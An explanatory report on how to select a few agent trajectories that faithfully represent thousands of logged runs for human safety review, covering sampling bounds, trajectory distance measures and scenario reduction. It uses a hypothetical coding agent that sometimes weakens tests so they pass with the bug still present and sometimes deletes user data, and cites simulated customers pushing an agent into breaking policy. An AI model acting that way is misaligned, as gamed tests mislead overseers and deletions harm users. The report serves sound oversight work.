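# Choosing a Few Examples That Faithfully Represent an AI Agent's Behaviour for Human Review

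## The task, and what a random draw already achieves

An AI agent is a computer system, usually a language model with access to tools, that works towards a goal over many steps with little human help. It runs commands, edits files or searches the web, reads what comes back, and chooses its next action. Developers test agents by running them thousands of times, and they record each run. Reviewers, such as a safety team, a regulator or a manager deciding whether to let the agent work on the company's code, then have to judge it from these records. They may have time to read only ten, and which ten they read will shape what they believe about the rest.

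### The records and the person who reads them

A trajectory is the full record of one run. It contains the instructions, the agent's reasoning, its actions, the outputs of its tools and the result. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, uses "transcript" for nearly the same thing, and other authors write "log". The pool is the set of all recorded trajectories. The underlying behaviour distribution is how often the agent does each thing across the tasks people give it.

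A selector, either a person or a program, picks a few trajectories, called the selection, from the pool. Each selected trajectory may have a weight, which is the share of the pool it represents. The reviewer reads the selection and then decides whether to deploy the agent, restrict it (for example, by taking away its permission to delete files), or investigate further.

European regulators already use a version of this approach. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 7.3, as given on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, developers who sign the code commit to sending the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as trajectories, from each relevant evaluation. They must also send any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a systemic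 risk, and more random samples if the AI Office asks.

Test scores alone leave out how the agent got its result, though they would be much quicker to read. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare two coding agents that both score zero. One fails through a small syntax error, and the other fails by deleting a Git branch, a whole line of work in a code repository.

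AI agents can produce more text than a reviewer can realistically read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run of almost 13 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word), which would take a person around 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The run came from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an evaluation that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to tackle the research questions of two unpublished papers. The main agent launched helper agents 79 times, and these wrote 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's part would miss most of the work. Shorter runs also add up. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 40 cybersecurity tasks with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5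 million tokens per attempt, which allows up to a billion tokens in total.

When runs last six days, evaluators can repeat them only a few times, and the pool may hold only a handful of enormous trajectories. The abstract of the ICML keynote *From Scores to Process Evidence* lists small samples and transcripts too large for consistent expert review among the difficulties of such evaluations. The hard part is then navigating a single record. Choosing ten examples matters most when there are many runs, each short enough for a person to read.

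Suppose developers have run a coding agent 10,000 times on bug reports. In 8,200 runs it fixes the bug (A). In 1,300 it fails and says so (B). In 480 it weakens a test so that the test passes with the bug still there (C). In 20 it deletes user data (D). The numbers are invented, but it is common for most runs to be ordinary, some to be dishonest in a way that an automatic score would count as success, and a very few to be disastrous. The reviewer will read ten trajectories.

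### Where information drops out

Information about the agent's behaviour is lost at three steps before the reviewer reaches a conclusion: collecting the pool, choosing a selection from it, and reading that selection.

The pool is itself a sample. If the runs are independent, chance error at this step is modest. For example, 20 deletions in 10,000 runs fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.12% to 0.31%. A bigger danger is that test conditions differ from real use. Kirgis and colleagues looked at a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer-service staff. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal reliability scores, but simulated customers who kept pushing talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often as Gemini. A pool with few pushy customers would contain little of that behaviour, and no method of choosing ten examples from the pool could correct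 for that.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of the problem for tests that start an agent at each of several milestones in a dangerous task. Suppose there are four milestones, evaluators make ten attempts at each, and every attempt fails. If each failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these forty test records show, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same records support that conclusion for only up to 10 attempts. Both results also assume that success rates in deployment are no higher than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the run, and the test cannot check that assumption.

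Clustering causes a less obvious loss of information. Suppose all 20 deletions came from one badly configured repository. A random draw from the pool would find a D just as often as before, but the 20 trajectories would count as closer to one observation when used as evidence about the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

The selector controls only which ten trajectories the reviewer reads. The other 9,990 go unread, and whether that matters depends on which ten were chosen. The reviewer then has to read the ten, notice what is in them and form a belief about the agent. A reviewer can miss a deletion on page 200, or see one deletion among ten examples and conclude that the agent deletes data a tenth of the time. Automated tools introduce other errors. Pilditch and colleagues warn that human reviewers can read too much into the output of scanners, which are programs that go through trajectories and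 flag a stated behaviour, often using a language model.

### Four things "faithful" can mean

People who ask for a faithful selection may want quite different things.

The most familiar requirement is that shares and means computed from the selection, using the weights if there are any, should be close to those of the pool. These include the share of bugs fixed (82%), the share of runs ending in an admitted failure (13%), and the mean cost or length of a run.

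A stronger requirement is that every question on a list written beforehand should have nearly the same answer in the selection as in the pool. A few averages amount to a short list, and a longer list makes the requirement stricter. For the coding agent, one natural question is how often it admits failure when it cannot fix the bug. B and C together contain the pool's 1,780 such runs, and the agent admits failure in 1,300 of them, or 73%.

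The reviewer may instead want the selection to include the tail, meaning behaviour that is rare, severe or both. This test checks only whether each such behaviour is present, so a selection can pass while getting every frequency wrong. Kirgis and colleagues make a related distinction about standards of proof. When looking for database deletions, a small number of confirmed incidents may be enough, and the error to avoid is missing one. Relating common behaviours to success or failure requires a well-calibrated classifier instead.

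Finally, a selection can be faithful in the sense that it leads the reviewer to the same decision they would make after reading everything. The other kinds of faithfulness arguably all serve this one. It is also the hardest kind to check, because nobody reads all 10,000 trajectories to compare, and the answer may differ between reviewers.

Ten places are too few to satisfy all of these at once. Suppose that a reviewer who had read the whole pool would deploy the agent without permission to delete files. A roughly proportional sample of eight A's, one B and one C gets the headline averages about right. But it suggests that the agent admits half of its failures, when the true figure is 73%, and it shows no deletions, so the reviewer may well deploy the agent with full permissions. Replacing one of the A's with a D adds a deletion. However, a reviewer who takes that sample at face value will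 think the agent destroys data in one run out of ten, fifty times the true rate, and may reject it outright. A sample of ten D's would get every average badly wrong, but a reviewer who knew that these were the worst cases out of 10,000 might still choose the right restriction.

Weights partly correct this problem, if the reviewer uses them. They also make it easy to omit rare behaviours without noticing. If we leave D out and add its 0.2% to C's weight, no behaviour's share is off by more than 0.2 percentage points. By that measure, using one of the ten places to show a deletion gains almost nothing.

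### What ten random draws contain

The simplest way to select trajectories is to draw them at random, and any more sophisticated method should have to do better than that. A random draw gives every trajectory the same chance of being chosen, and nobody has to judge which trajectories resemble each other. The person running the draw also has little room to make the agent look better than it is, at least if others can check the draw.

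Averaged over many random draws, the shares in the selection match those in the pool exactly, but a single set of ten matches them only roughly. The number of A's varies around 8.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and one time in seven all ten trajectories are A's.

For rarer behaviour, let p be its share of the pool. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

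1 − (1 − p)^n.

For deletions, p is 0.002, so ten draws have a 1 − 0.998^10, or 2.0%, chance of including at least one. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives the draws needed for a 95% chance, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Behaviour | Share of the pool | Chance of at least one in ten draws | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the bug | 82% | nearly 100% | 2 |
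| B: fails and says so | 13% | 75% | 22 |
| C: weakens a test | 4.8% | 39% | 61 |
| D: deletes user data | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1,497 |

The formula assumes that each trajectory goes back into the pool after it is drawn. A sensible selector would not show the same trajectory twice, and avoiding repeats helps a little when the sample is large. After a reviewer reads n different trajectories, each of the 20 deletions is still unread with probability 1 − n/10,000, so the chance that all 20 are unread is close to (1 − n/10,000)^20. That chance falls to 5% at about 1,390 trajectories. For a selection of ten, avoiding repeats makes too little difference to matter.

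In six draws out of ten, the reviewer sees neither a C nor a D. Every selected trajectory is either a fix or an honest failure, so the agent looks competent and candid. This happens without any mistake by the selector or the reviewer.

With five random samples, the minimum in the EU Code, a reviewer would have a 1.0% chance of seeing a deletion and a 22% chance of seeing a weakened test. To see rare behaviour, reviewers must therefore rely mainly on the Code's separate requirement for trajectories that bear on a systemic risk, which the developer can supply only if it has found them. Dubois and colleagues also advise analysts to oversample small but critical categories, such as mental-health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations.

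### What ten clean draws rule out

If the reviewer reads ten random trajectories and finds no deletion, the observed rate is zero, but many agents that sometimes delete data would produce the same result. The useful figure is the highest deletion rate that is reasonably consistent with finding none in ten trajectories.

If the true rate is p, a clean set of n has probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. Choose a small error probability α, usually 0.05, and find the rate at which a clean set would be only that likely:

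(1 − p)^n = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With n = 10 and α = 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or 26%. So ten clean trajectories are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that deletes user data in a quarter of its runs. The 95% describes the procedure. A reviewer who follows this rule will state a limit below the true rate at most one time in twenty, whatever that rate is.

Medical statisticians have known the result for decades, because small trials often record no cases of a feared side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same expression and warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence. They also use it to work out how many patients a trial needs. For example, up to 31% of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin can expect irreversible hearing loss. If seven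 patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence.

For larger samples, the 95% limit is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples above 30. For a sample of ten it gives 30%, which is slightly too high.

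People who test AI systems now use the same arithmetic to plan their tests. By the rule of three, *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, needs a few hundred runs without damage in each condition to show that the damage rate is below 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that it takes about 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the coding agent's deletion rate is below 0.2% would take 1,497 trajectories without a deletion. This matches the last row of the table because both figures come from the equation 0.998^n = 0.05.

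All of this concerns one behaviour named in advance, but a reviewer usually worries about several. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) covers samples in which each unit can show more than one behaviour, as a trajectory might include both a weakened test and a deletion. A limit that holds at once for every unseen behaviour on a list of M is about ln(M/α)/n. With ten draws, the exact limit rises from 26% for one behaviour to 45% for a list of twenty, the same limit that five clean draws give for a single behaviour. Colombi and colleagues point out that shortening the list afterwards to the behaviours that failed to turn up breaks the guarantee. If the list has no end, no useful limit that depends only on the sample size can hold in every case, but they offer limits that use the pattern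 of what has appeared, under a mild condition on the rates. For an agent that can act freely on a computer, the list of possible behaviours is probably closer to endless than to twenty.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would recognise a deletion when reading the trajectory. If they would catch only half of them, ten clean readings put an upper limit of 26% on the rate of noticed deletions, and therefore 52% on the rate of all deletions. Missed deletions could easily be the larger problem when trajectories are long.

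The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as an estimate. A company that plans 1,000 runs a day and uses 26% as the deletion rate will expect 260 deletions a day, and by that reasoning it would reject every agent it judged from ten clean examples. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that upper limits meant to be conservative can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend that the reviewer express existing knowledge as a prior distribution over the rate, then update it with the sample. The choice of prior matters a great deal. After ten clean draws, a flat prior gives an expected rate of 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing about the rate, gives 4.5%. Ten trajectories are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth, so a reviewer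 who has the deletion record of the agent's previous version would do better to base the prior on that.

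## Deciding when two trajectories count as similar

Unlike a random draw, methods that try to be more representative need to measure how similar trajectories are, because each example the reviewer reads has to stand for many similar ones that nobody will read. They measure this with a distance, a rule that takes two trajectories and returns a smaller number the more alike they are.

The choice of distance determines much of the result before any selection method runs. In both the coding agent's honest fixes (A) and the runs in which it weakens a test (C), the agent reads some files, edits one and runs the tests, which pass. A distance based only on kinds of action will put A and C in one group, so an honest fix may represent 480 dishonest ones. If the distance also accounts for which file the agent edited, it might separate A from C.

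### Two runs that differ in one command

Suppose an agent completes two runs of twenty actions each. In both, it creates a temporary folder, fixes a bug and then deletes a folder. The first run deletes the temporary folder with `rm -rf /tmp/build`, while the second deletes the user's data with `rm -rf /home/ana/records`. The two transcripts are otherwise identical. We call these runs the deletion pair.

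The style pair is two harmless runs that make the same fix to another bug. In one, the agent reads the file, edits it and runs the tests. In the other, it searches the code, reads the file, runs the tests, makes the edit and runs the tests again, explaining itself at length throughout. A reviewer would want the deletion pair to be far apart and would care much less about how far apart the style pair is.

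| What the distance compares | Deletion pair | Style pair |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tools used | 0 | 0.40 |
| Order of full commands | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Set of tools used | 0 | 0.25 |
| Files and folders touched | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average of the text embeddings of all steps | at most 0.10 | usually larger |
| Traits of style | 0 | above 0 |
| The trait "destroys user data" | 1 | 0 |
| Money spent | 0 | above 0 |
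| User files lost | the whole folder | 0 |

Six of these nine distances rate the deletion pair as more similar than the other pair. A selector using one of these six could easily choose the harmless clean-up to represent the trajectory that lost the user's data. Reviewers can infer little about deletions from closeness in such a distance, because closeness guarantees similar behaviour only if behaviour changes little between neighbouring trajectories.

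### Comparing actions

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In the style pair, inserting a search and an extra test turns the short run into the long one, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.40. In the deletion pair, both runs use the same tools in the same order, so the distance is 0. Comparing full commands instead gives one substitution in twenty, or 0.05. Every substitution counts equally, whether the new command is a spelling variant or does serious damage.

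*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) considers edit distance alongside several simpler measures. One checks only whether the first actions match. Another compares the sets of action types, leaving out order and repetition. A third compares how often each type occurs, which captures repetition but not order or length.

How similar two trajectories look depends on which of these measures the selector uses. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) placed 100 language models on a map and checked whether neighbours behaved alike. They compared the same models and runs on three measures in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Neighbours were closer to each other than to the remaining models by 0.52 standard deviations on the mix of actions, 0.88 on edit distance and 0.96 on pairs of consecutive actions. The resemblance faded by about the thirtieth neighbour,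 and Fujikawa and colleagues warn that their map shows which models are similar but not how different the distant ones are. This is a problem when choosing ten examples from 10,000 runs, because most runs will have no example close by.

Leaving out the arguments of commands when comparing trajectories is often defensible. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. Across repeats of a task, the sequences of tools had a mean similarity of 0.87, and the arguments only 0.69. But variation in the arguments had no significant relation to success, and much of it was trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. The deletion pair is an exception, because the harm depends entirely on an argument. The study averaged over ordinary office tasks with simulated tools, so its results don't show how serious it would be to overlook such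 an exception.

One could compare what the actions mean. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses a classifier to label whether one action entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Its distance measure also counts later divergence, with less weight. In the deletion pair nothing diverges later, so the distance depends entirely on how the classifier labels two commands. In a real run, the missing data would often cause later errors, which would increase the distance.

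### Comparing graphs of tools and files

Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that even the order of events can mislead, because an agent may reuse a file from many steps earlier, while two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. Their system turns a log into a graph. The nodes are tool calls and their inputs and outputs, and an edge appears when a later call refers to an earlier output.

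For the deletion pair, such a graph could show an important difference that a list of tool names would miss, which is whether the agent had created what it deleted. The temporary folder has an edge from the step that created it, but the user's records have no such edge because no step in the log produced them.

A cruder version compares only the sets of files and folders touched. Suppose both runs in the deletion pair touch a source file, a test file and the temporary folder, and one also touches the records. They share three of the four, so their distance is 0.25. The two runs in the style pair touch the same files, so their distance is 0. This is the ranking a reviewer would want, but partly by luck, because the distance would still be 0.25 if the agent had deleted a second temporary folder instead of the records.

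Graphs are also harder to compare than sequences. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) links actions by their order in time and their place in the code, and adds a compact text version because the graphs can be too detailed to compare. Wu and colleagues match calls across runs by a weighted sum of similarities in tool, inputs, outputs and position in the graph. They have not yet tuned the weights or tested the system on very long traces or large collections.

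### Comparing text

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to handle a long trajectory is to embed each step and average the results. If every embedding has length 1, any two are at most 2 apart, so changing one step out of n moves the average by at most 2/n. That is 0.10 for a run of twenty steps and 0.002 for a run of a thousand. Differences in style affect the wording of nearly every step, so their effect on the average does not shrink as the run gets longer.

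Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, makes the same complaint about averaging. Standard methods for finding anomalies without labelled examples, applied to ready-made embeddings, reached an F1 score of at most 0.69. (F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that were right, and 1 is perfect.)

Another problem with raw text is that it reflects wording and topic as much as behaviour. Yagubyan found that final answers were identical less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had used the same tools in the same order. Two runs that both weaken tests may share few words if they work in different repositories, and an honest run may share most of its words with a dishonest one in the same repository.

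Cleaning the text before comparing trajectories helps reduce the influence of topic. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) mask repository names, remove words such as "passed" that reveal the result, and replace automatically generated file paths with a placeholder. Cleaning can also remove differences that matter. In the deletion pair, a path rule broad enough to match both folders would make the two transcripts identical.

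Their experiment is probably the closest existing test of choosing a small subset by distances between trajectories. They wanted to pick benchmark tasks to rerun after each change to an agent, so that the success rate on the subset would track the rate on the full set. They tested 76 selection methods on 31,779 trajectories. The best method grouped tasks by how often earlier runs had solved them, then picked the tasks nearest each group's average embedding. With subsets of 5% and 10% (about 12 and 25 of 250 tasks in the main experiments), its average error was 3–11% lower than that of random draws from the same groups.

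Dropping the groups raised the error by 30–37%, and replacing them with clusters of similar behaviour raised it by 9–16%. So the record of past success mattered more than what the embeddings added. Embeddings that kept the order of steps mostly did no better than averaged ones. Ayyad and colleagues measured only success rates, though, and they note that a method that picks the most typical runs may miss unusual failures.

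### Comparing labelled traits

A selector can have scanners score each trajectory on a list of traits, such as "plans before acting" or "destroys user data", and compare the scores instead of the text. The distance then depends entirely on the list. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses twelve features that a program can count, including length, edits, tests and errors. The deletion pair would differ on only one of these, average message length. The path to the user's records is seven characters longer than the path to the temporary folder, which changes the average over twenty messages by about a third of a character.

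In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 trajectories and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models. A language model labelled each step with kinds of behaviour, such as planning or executing, and a dictionary-based program measured the agent's word choice. They kept the 79 of 318 candidate features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

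The features they kept are very repeatable. For those based on actions, averages from one half of the trajectories agreed closely with averages from the other half, with reliabilities from 0.85 to 0.98. But when a person labelled 56 steps by hand, their labels agreed poorly with the model's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 overall and below zero for the label "evaluate". The high reliabilities don't show that the model's labels are correct, because a labeller that makes the same mistake every time also produces stable features. The check was small, with one annotator and eight trajectories, and some of the disagreement may come from vague categories.

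Zhao and colleagues wanted to describe what is characteristic of each model, so they discarded features driven by only a few trajectories. A reviewer worried about 20 deletions in 10,000 runs needs those features. Both commands in the deletion pair would presumably count as "executing", so that label would not distinguish them.

Automatic scores agree with human scores much better for some traits than for others. *AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 30 trajectories, mostly of web browsing. The correlation was 0.78 for how well the agent broke down its task and 0.39 for how well it backtracked and explored, with a mean of 0.57. Anyone who uses trait scores to select examples should therefore check each trait separately, and should run a separate test of how often scanners miss severe behaviour.

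The most careful evidence on whether results depend on the representation comes from a study of users rather than agents. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing with conversations from 24 programs that imitate users. A language model described each user's behaviour under six headings. The researchers embedded the descriptions, sorted them into 500 clusters, and compared how real and simulated users were spread over the clusters.

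Fifteen people then saw sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and correctly picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Because they judged the descriptions rather than the conversations, the test does not show that the descriptions matched the conversations. Changing the embedding model, the clustering method or the number of clusters left the ranking of the 24 programs much the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.80.

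Changing the embedded text, however, had a large effect. For coding, the measured gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and real users was 0.042 with raw conversations and 0.427 with descriptions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 0.059 and 0.246. Claude therefore appears to imitate users better on raw text, and Gemini on descriptions. Mehri and colleagues attribute the small gaps on raw text to shared words and topics, which is plausible because each program received the real user's goal. Someone selecting trajectories should therefore consider what text to embed before considering which clustering method to use.

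### Comparing outcomes

A distance can also compare only the outcomes of the runs, such as files changed, tests passing, money spent and records lost. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) does this for plans, measuring how much the final state after a model's plan differs from the final state after a person's. This is the most direct approach for the deletion pair, provided that somebody recorded the user's files, because money spent and tests passed are the same in both runs.

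Comparing trajectories by outcome misses what the agent attempted and how it reached the result. If file permissions had stopped the agent from deleting the records, the user's data would have been intact, as if the agent had never tried. A run that fixes the code and a run that weakens the tests both end with passing tests, so they look the same unless the outcome measure includes changes to the tests.

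The obvious remedy is to combine distances, which requires choosing weights. Suppose the combined distance is (1 − w) times the edit distance on full commands, plus w if exactly one of the two runs destroyed user data. The deletion pair then scores 0.05(1 − w) + w and the style pair 0.40(1 − w), so the deletion pair is farther apart only if w is above about 0.26. The right value of w can't be computed from the pool of runs, because it expresses how much data loss matters compared with working style. Whoever builds the selector should disclose w, and ideally the reviewer should choose it.

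### Summaries, whole runs and segments

Long trajectories often need shortening before anyone can compare them, but a summary can remove the difference between them. If a language model summarises both runs in the deletion pair as "fixed the bug and removed unneeded files", any distance computed from those summaries is 0, and a better embedding cannot recover the missing detail. The descriptions that Mehri and colleagues used also omit detail, which is how they remove topic. It seems sensible to require every summary to list irreversible actions and their exact targets, taken from the commands and tool outputs, because relying on the agent's own account would give it some influence over the comparison.

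Even a model that reads the full record may overlook the important step. *TripletAD* (2026) uses a benchmark of otherwise correct runs, each with one error planted at a known step, and cites a best result of 73.9% for language models asked to find that step in text traces. Its own method gives each step a separate embedding, which includes the result the agent received, so that averaging cannot hide a single bad step.

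For ranking, the choice between comparing steps and comparing whole trajectories may matter less than one would expect. Fujikawa and colleagues built their map both ways and compared each version with differences in behaviour measured by running eight models. The correlation was 0.90 for steps and 0.86 for whole trajectories. But both versions overestimated the size of the differences, by a median factor of 7.5 for steps and 74 for whole trajectories. This may be because, in their analysis, the error bound grows with the length of the run for steps and with the square of the length for whole trajectories.

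Working with segments also changes what the weights measure. If every run of the coding agent had twenty steps, the 20 deletions would make up 0.2% of runs but only 0.01% of steps. If lengths vary, a run of a thousand steps counts fifty times as much as a run of twenty. A segment can also be impossible to judge alone, because deleting `/home/ana/records` is fine if the user asked for it fifteen steps earlier. When runs are short enough to read, a reasonable compromise is to search by segment, show the reviewer the whole run and count weights in runs. For runs too long to read, such as the six-day research run with its 79 helper agents, the reviewer will have to work from segments, each shown with the instructions and the surrounding steps.

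## Scenario reduction: choosing examples by transport distance

Once a selector has a distance between trajectories, it can look for the ten that together lie closest to the whole pool. Mathematicians who help plan electricity production have worked on the same problem for more than twenty years. They call it scenario reduction, which means replacing a distribution on many points with a distribution on a few points that is close to the original, as measured by a specified distance.

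### Where the method comes from

Stochastic programming looks for the best decision when the outcome depends on something uncertain. *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003) applies it to a power system with 25 coal and gas units and seven pumped-storage hydro units. The operator must plan a week of production before knowing how much electricity customers will use. A scenario is one possible course of demand, hour by hour. Allowing for low, medium or high demand on each of six days gives 3^6, or 729, scenarios.

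Planning for a single scenario involved 4,200 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to run a given unit in a given hour, so planning for all 729 at once was a very large computation. Dupačová and colleagues therefore looked for a few scenarios, with new probabilities, that would lead to nearly the same plan. Heitsch and Römisch refined the algorithms in *Scenario reduction algorithms in stochastic programming* (2003). Power companies could soon use ready-made versions. Gröwe-Kuska, Heitsch and Römisch report in *Scenario Reduction and Scenario Tree Construction for Power Management Problems* that the modelling system GAMS has included the algorithms since May 2002.

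Applied to an agent, the method treats each trajectory in the pool as a scenario and the selection as the reduced set. The mathematics is the same, but a person uses the result instead of a program. In power planning, a program multiplies the cost in each scenario by that scenario's probability and picks the plan with the lowest total, whereas a reviewer reads ten transcripts and forms an opinion.

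### The distance as a shipping problem

Each of the 10,000 runs in the pool has probability 1/10,000. To turn the pool into the selection, we move each run's probability to one of the ten selected runs. We multiply each amount moved by the distance it travels, then add up the results. The transport distance, also called the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance, is the smallest total that any way of moving the probability can give.

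In symbols, let run i have weight p_i in the pool, let example j have weight q_j in the selection, and let d(i, j) be the distance between them. If π_ij is the amount shipped from i to j, the transport distance W is the smallest possible value of

Σ_i Σ_j π_ij d(i, j),

where no shipment is negative, the shipments out of each run i add up to p_i, and the shipments into each example j add up to q_j. This is the type 1 distance. The type 2 distance squares each d(i, j) before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so a few long shipments count for more.

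Finding the cheapest shipments usually means solving a linear program. Dupačová and colleagues proved that this is unnecessary if the selector can set the weights freely. Once we fix the ten examples, nothing limits how much each may receive, so every pile goes to the nearest one. An example's weight is then its own share of the pool plus the shares of all the unshown runs that are closer to it than to any other example. The transport distance becomes

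W = Σ_i p_i · min_j d(i, j),

the average distance from a run to its nearest example. All that remains is to decide which ten runs to show. That is the k-median clustering problem, which asks for the k points that make the average distance to the nearest of them as small as possible.

If six equally likely runs lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 on a line and there is room for two examples, the best choice is the runs at 1 and 11. The 1/6 probability on each of the runs at 0 and 2 moves a distance of 1 to the run at 1, and the probability on the runs at 10 and 12 moves the same distance to the run at 11. The transport distance is 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, and each example has a weight of 1/2.

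An example's weight shows how many runs it represents, but not how well it represents them. An example with a weight of 30% might have 3,000 near-copies in the pool, or it might be a poor match for 3,000 unusual runs that no other example matches better. The reviewer can tell these cases apart if the selector prints each example's average distance to the runs it represents.

### Finding the best ten

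Forward selection, the simplest algorithm, is greedy. It first picks the best single example, then repeatedly adds the run that most reduces the transport distance until it has enough examples. On the six runs, the runs at 2 and 10 tie as the best single example, with an average distance of 5. If the algorithm picks 2, its best second pick is 11, which gives a transport distance of 5/6. It can't reach 4/6 because it never removes a run it has picked.

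Backward reduction starts from the full pool and repeatedly deletes the run whose removal raises the distance least. On the six runs, it ends with a distance of anywhere from 4/6 to 6/6, depending on how it breaks ties. When Dupačová and colleagues cut their 729 scenarios to ten, forward selection did slightly better than backward reduction, as it did for most of the small selections they tried. Forward selection also takes only ten steps to cut 10,000 runs to ten, while backward reduction takes 9,990.

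Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues (2017) prove in *Scenario Reduction Revisited* that the result of greedy selection can be worse than the best possible one by an arbitrarily large factor. Their counterexample has four tight clusters at the points of a compass, one lone run in the middle, and room for four examples. The lone run is the best single example, so forward selection takes it first and has only three places left for the four clusters. With 2,500 runs in each cluster, a quarter of the pool has no example that closely resembles it, and the transport distance is about 2,500 times the optimum. In a pool of trajectories, the lone run might be an odd one in which the agent does a little of everything. K-means, the most common clustering algorithm, can also be arbitrarily worse than the optimum when it starts from randomly chosen points.

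Local search corrects this mistake. It starts from any ten runs and replaces one example with an unshown run if the swap lowers the transport distance. It stops when no swap helps. Starting from 2 and 11 in the six-run example, it replaces 2 with 1 and reaches the optimum. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues use an earlier result on k-median clustering to show that the type 1 distance it reaches is never more than five times the optimum. Allowing several swaps at once lowers the bound to just over three times the optimum.

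Integer programming can solve the problem exactly. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each run to record whether the run is kept, and it allows shipments only to kept runs. For 10,000 runs, there are 10,000 of these variables and 100 million possible shipments. In 2017, standard software could solve problems with up to about 1,000 points.

Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues compared these algorithms by reducing the colours in 24 photographs from about 1,000 to between 2 and 512. Greedy selection took about two seconds on average, local search starting from the greedy result took under three, and the exact method took 22 minutes. In a portrait reduced to 16 colours, greedy selection got the yellow around the subject's eye wrong, while local search produced a picture almost indistinguishable from the exact method's. For choosing ten trajectories, greedy selection followed by local search seems the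 sensible default, since local search adds very little time.

### Real runs and invented composites

The best representative of a cluster is often a point that matches no actual run, such as the average of the cluster's members. Power planners can use such a point because the average of several demand curves is also a demand curve, but 800 transcripts can't be averaged into one that a reviewer could read. A language model could write a "typical" transcript, but it wouldn't be evidence of the agent's behaviour, because the agent never did what it describes.

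Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues showed that the best selection of real runs has a transport distance at most √2 times that of the best composites for type 2, and at most twice as large for type 1. The type 2 bound can be proved by shifting and scaling a cluster so that its average is at zero and the mean squared distance from the average is 1. The mean squared distance from a real run to all the runs in its cluster is then 1 plus the square of that run's distance from the average. At least one run has a squared distance from the average of 1 or less, so choosing it gives a mean squared distance of at most 2. The type 2 distance is the square root of this mean, so it is at most √2, compared with 1 for the average. Runs spread evenly round a circle reach this limit because they are all equally far from the average.

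Insisting on real runs therefore adds little error compared with the other errors in this report, but weighted totals may no longer match those of the full set, as they automatically do when the representative is an average. Power analysts correct this by rescaling the chosen scenario's values until the totals agree, as Sangadiev, Gonzalez-Castellanos and Pozo (2022) explain in *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods*. Nobody can rescale a transcript, but the selector can compute simple averages, such as cost and length, from the whole pool and print them next to the examples.

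### Why ten examples may represent almost nothing

How close can ten examples get to 10,000 runs? Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues give a limit that holds for every pool. If all n runs fit in a ball of radius r, the best m composites have a transport distance of at most

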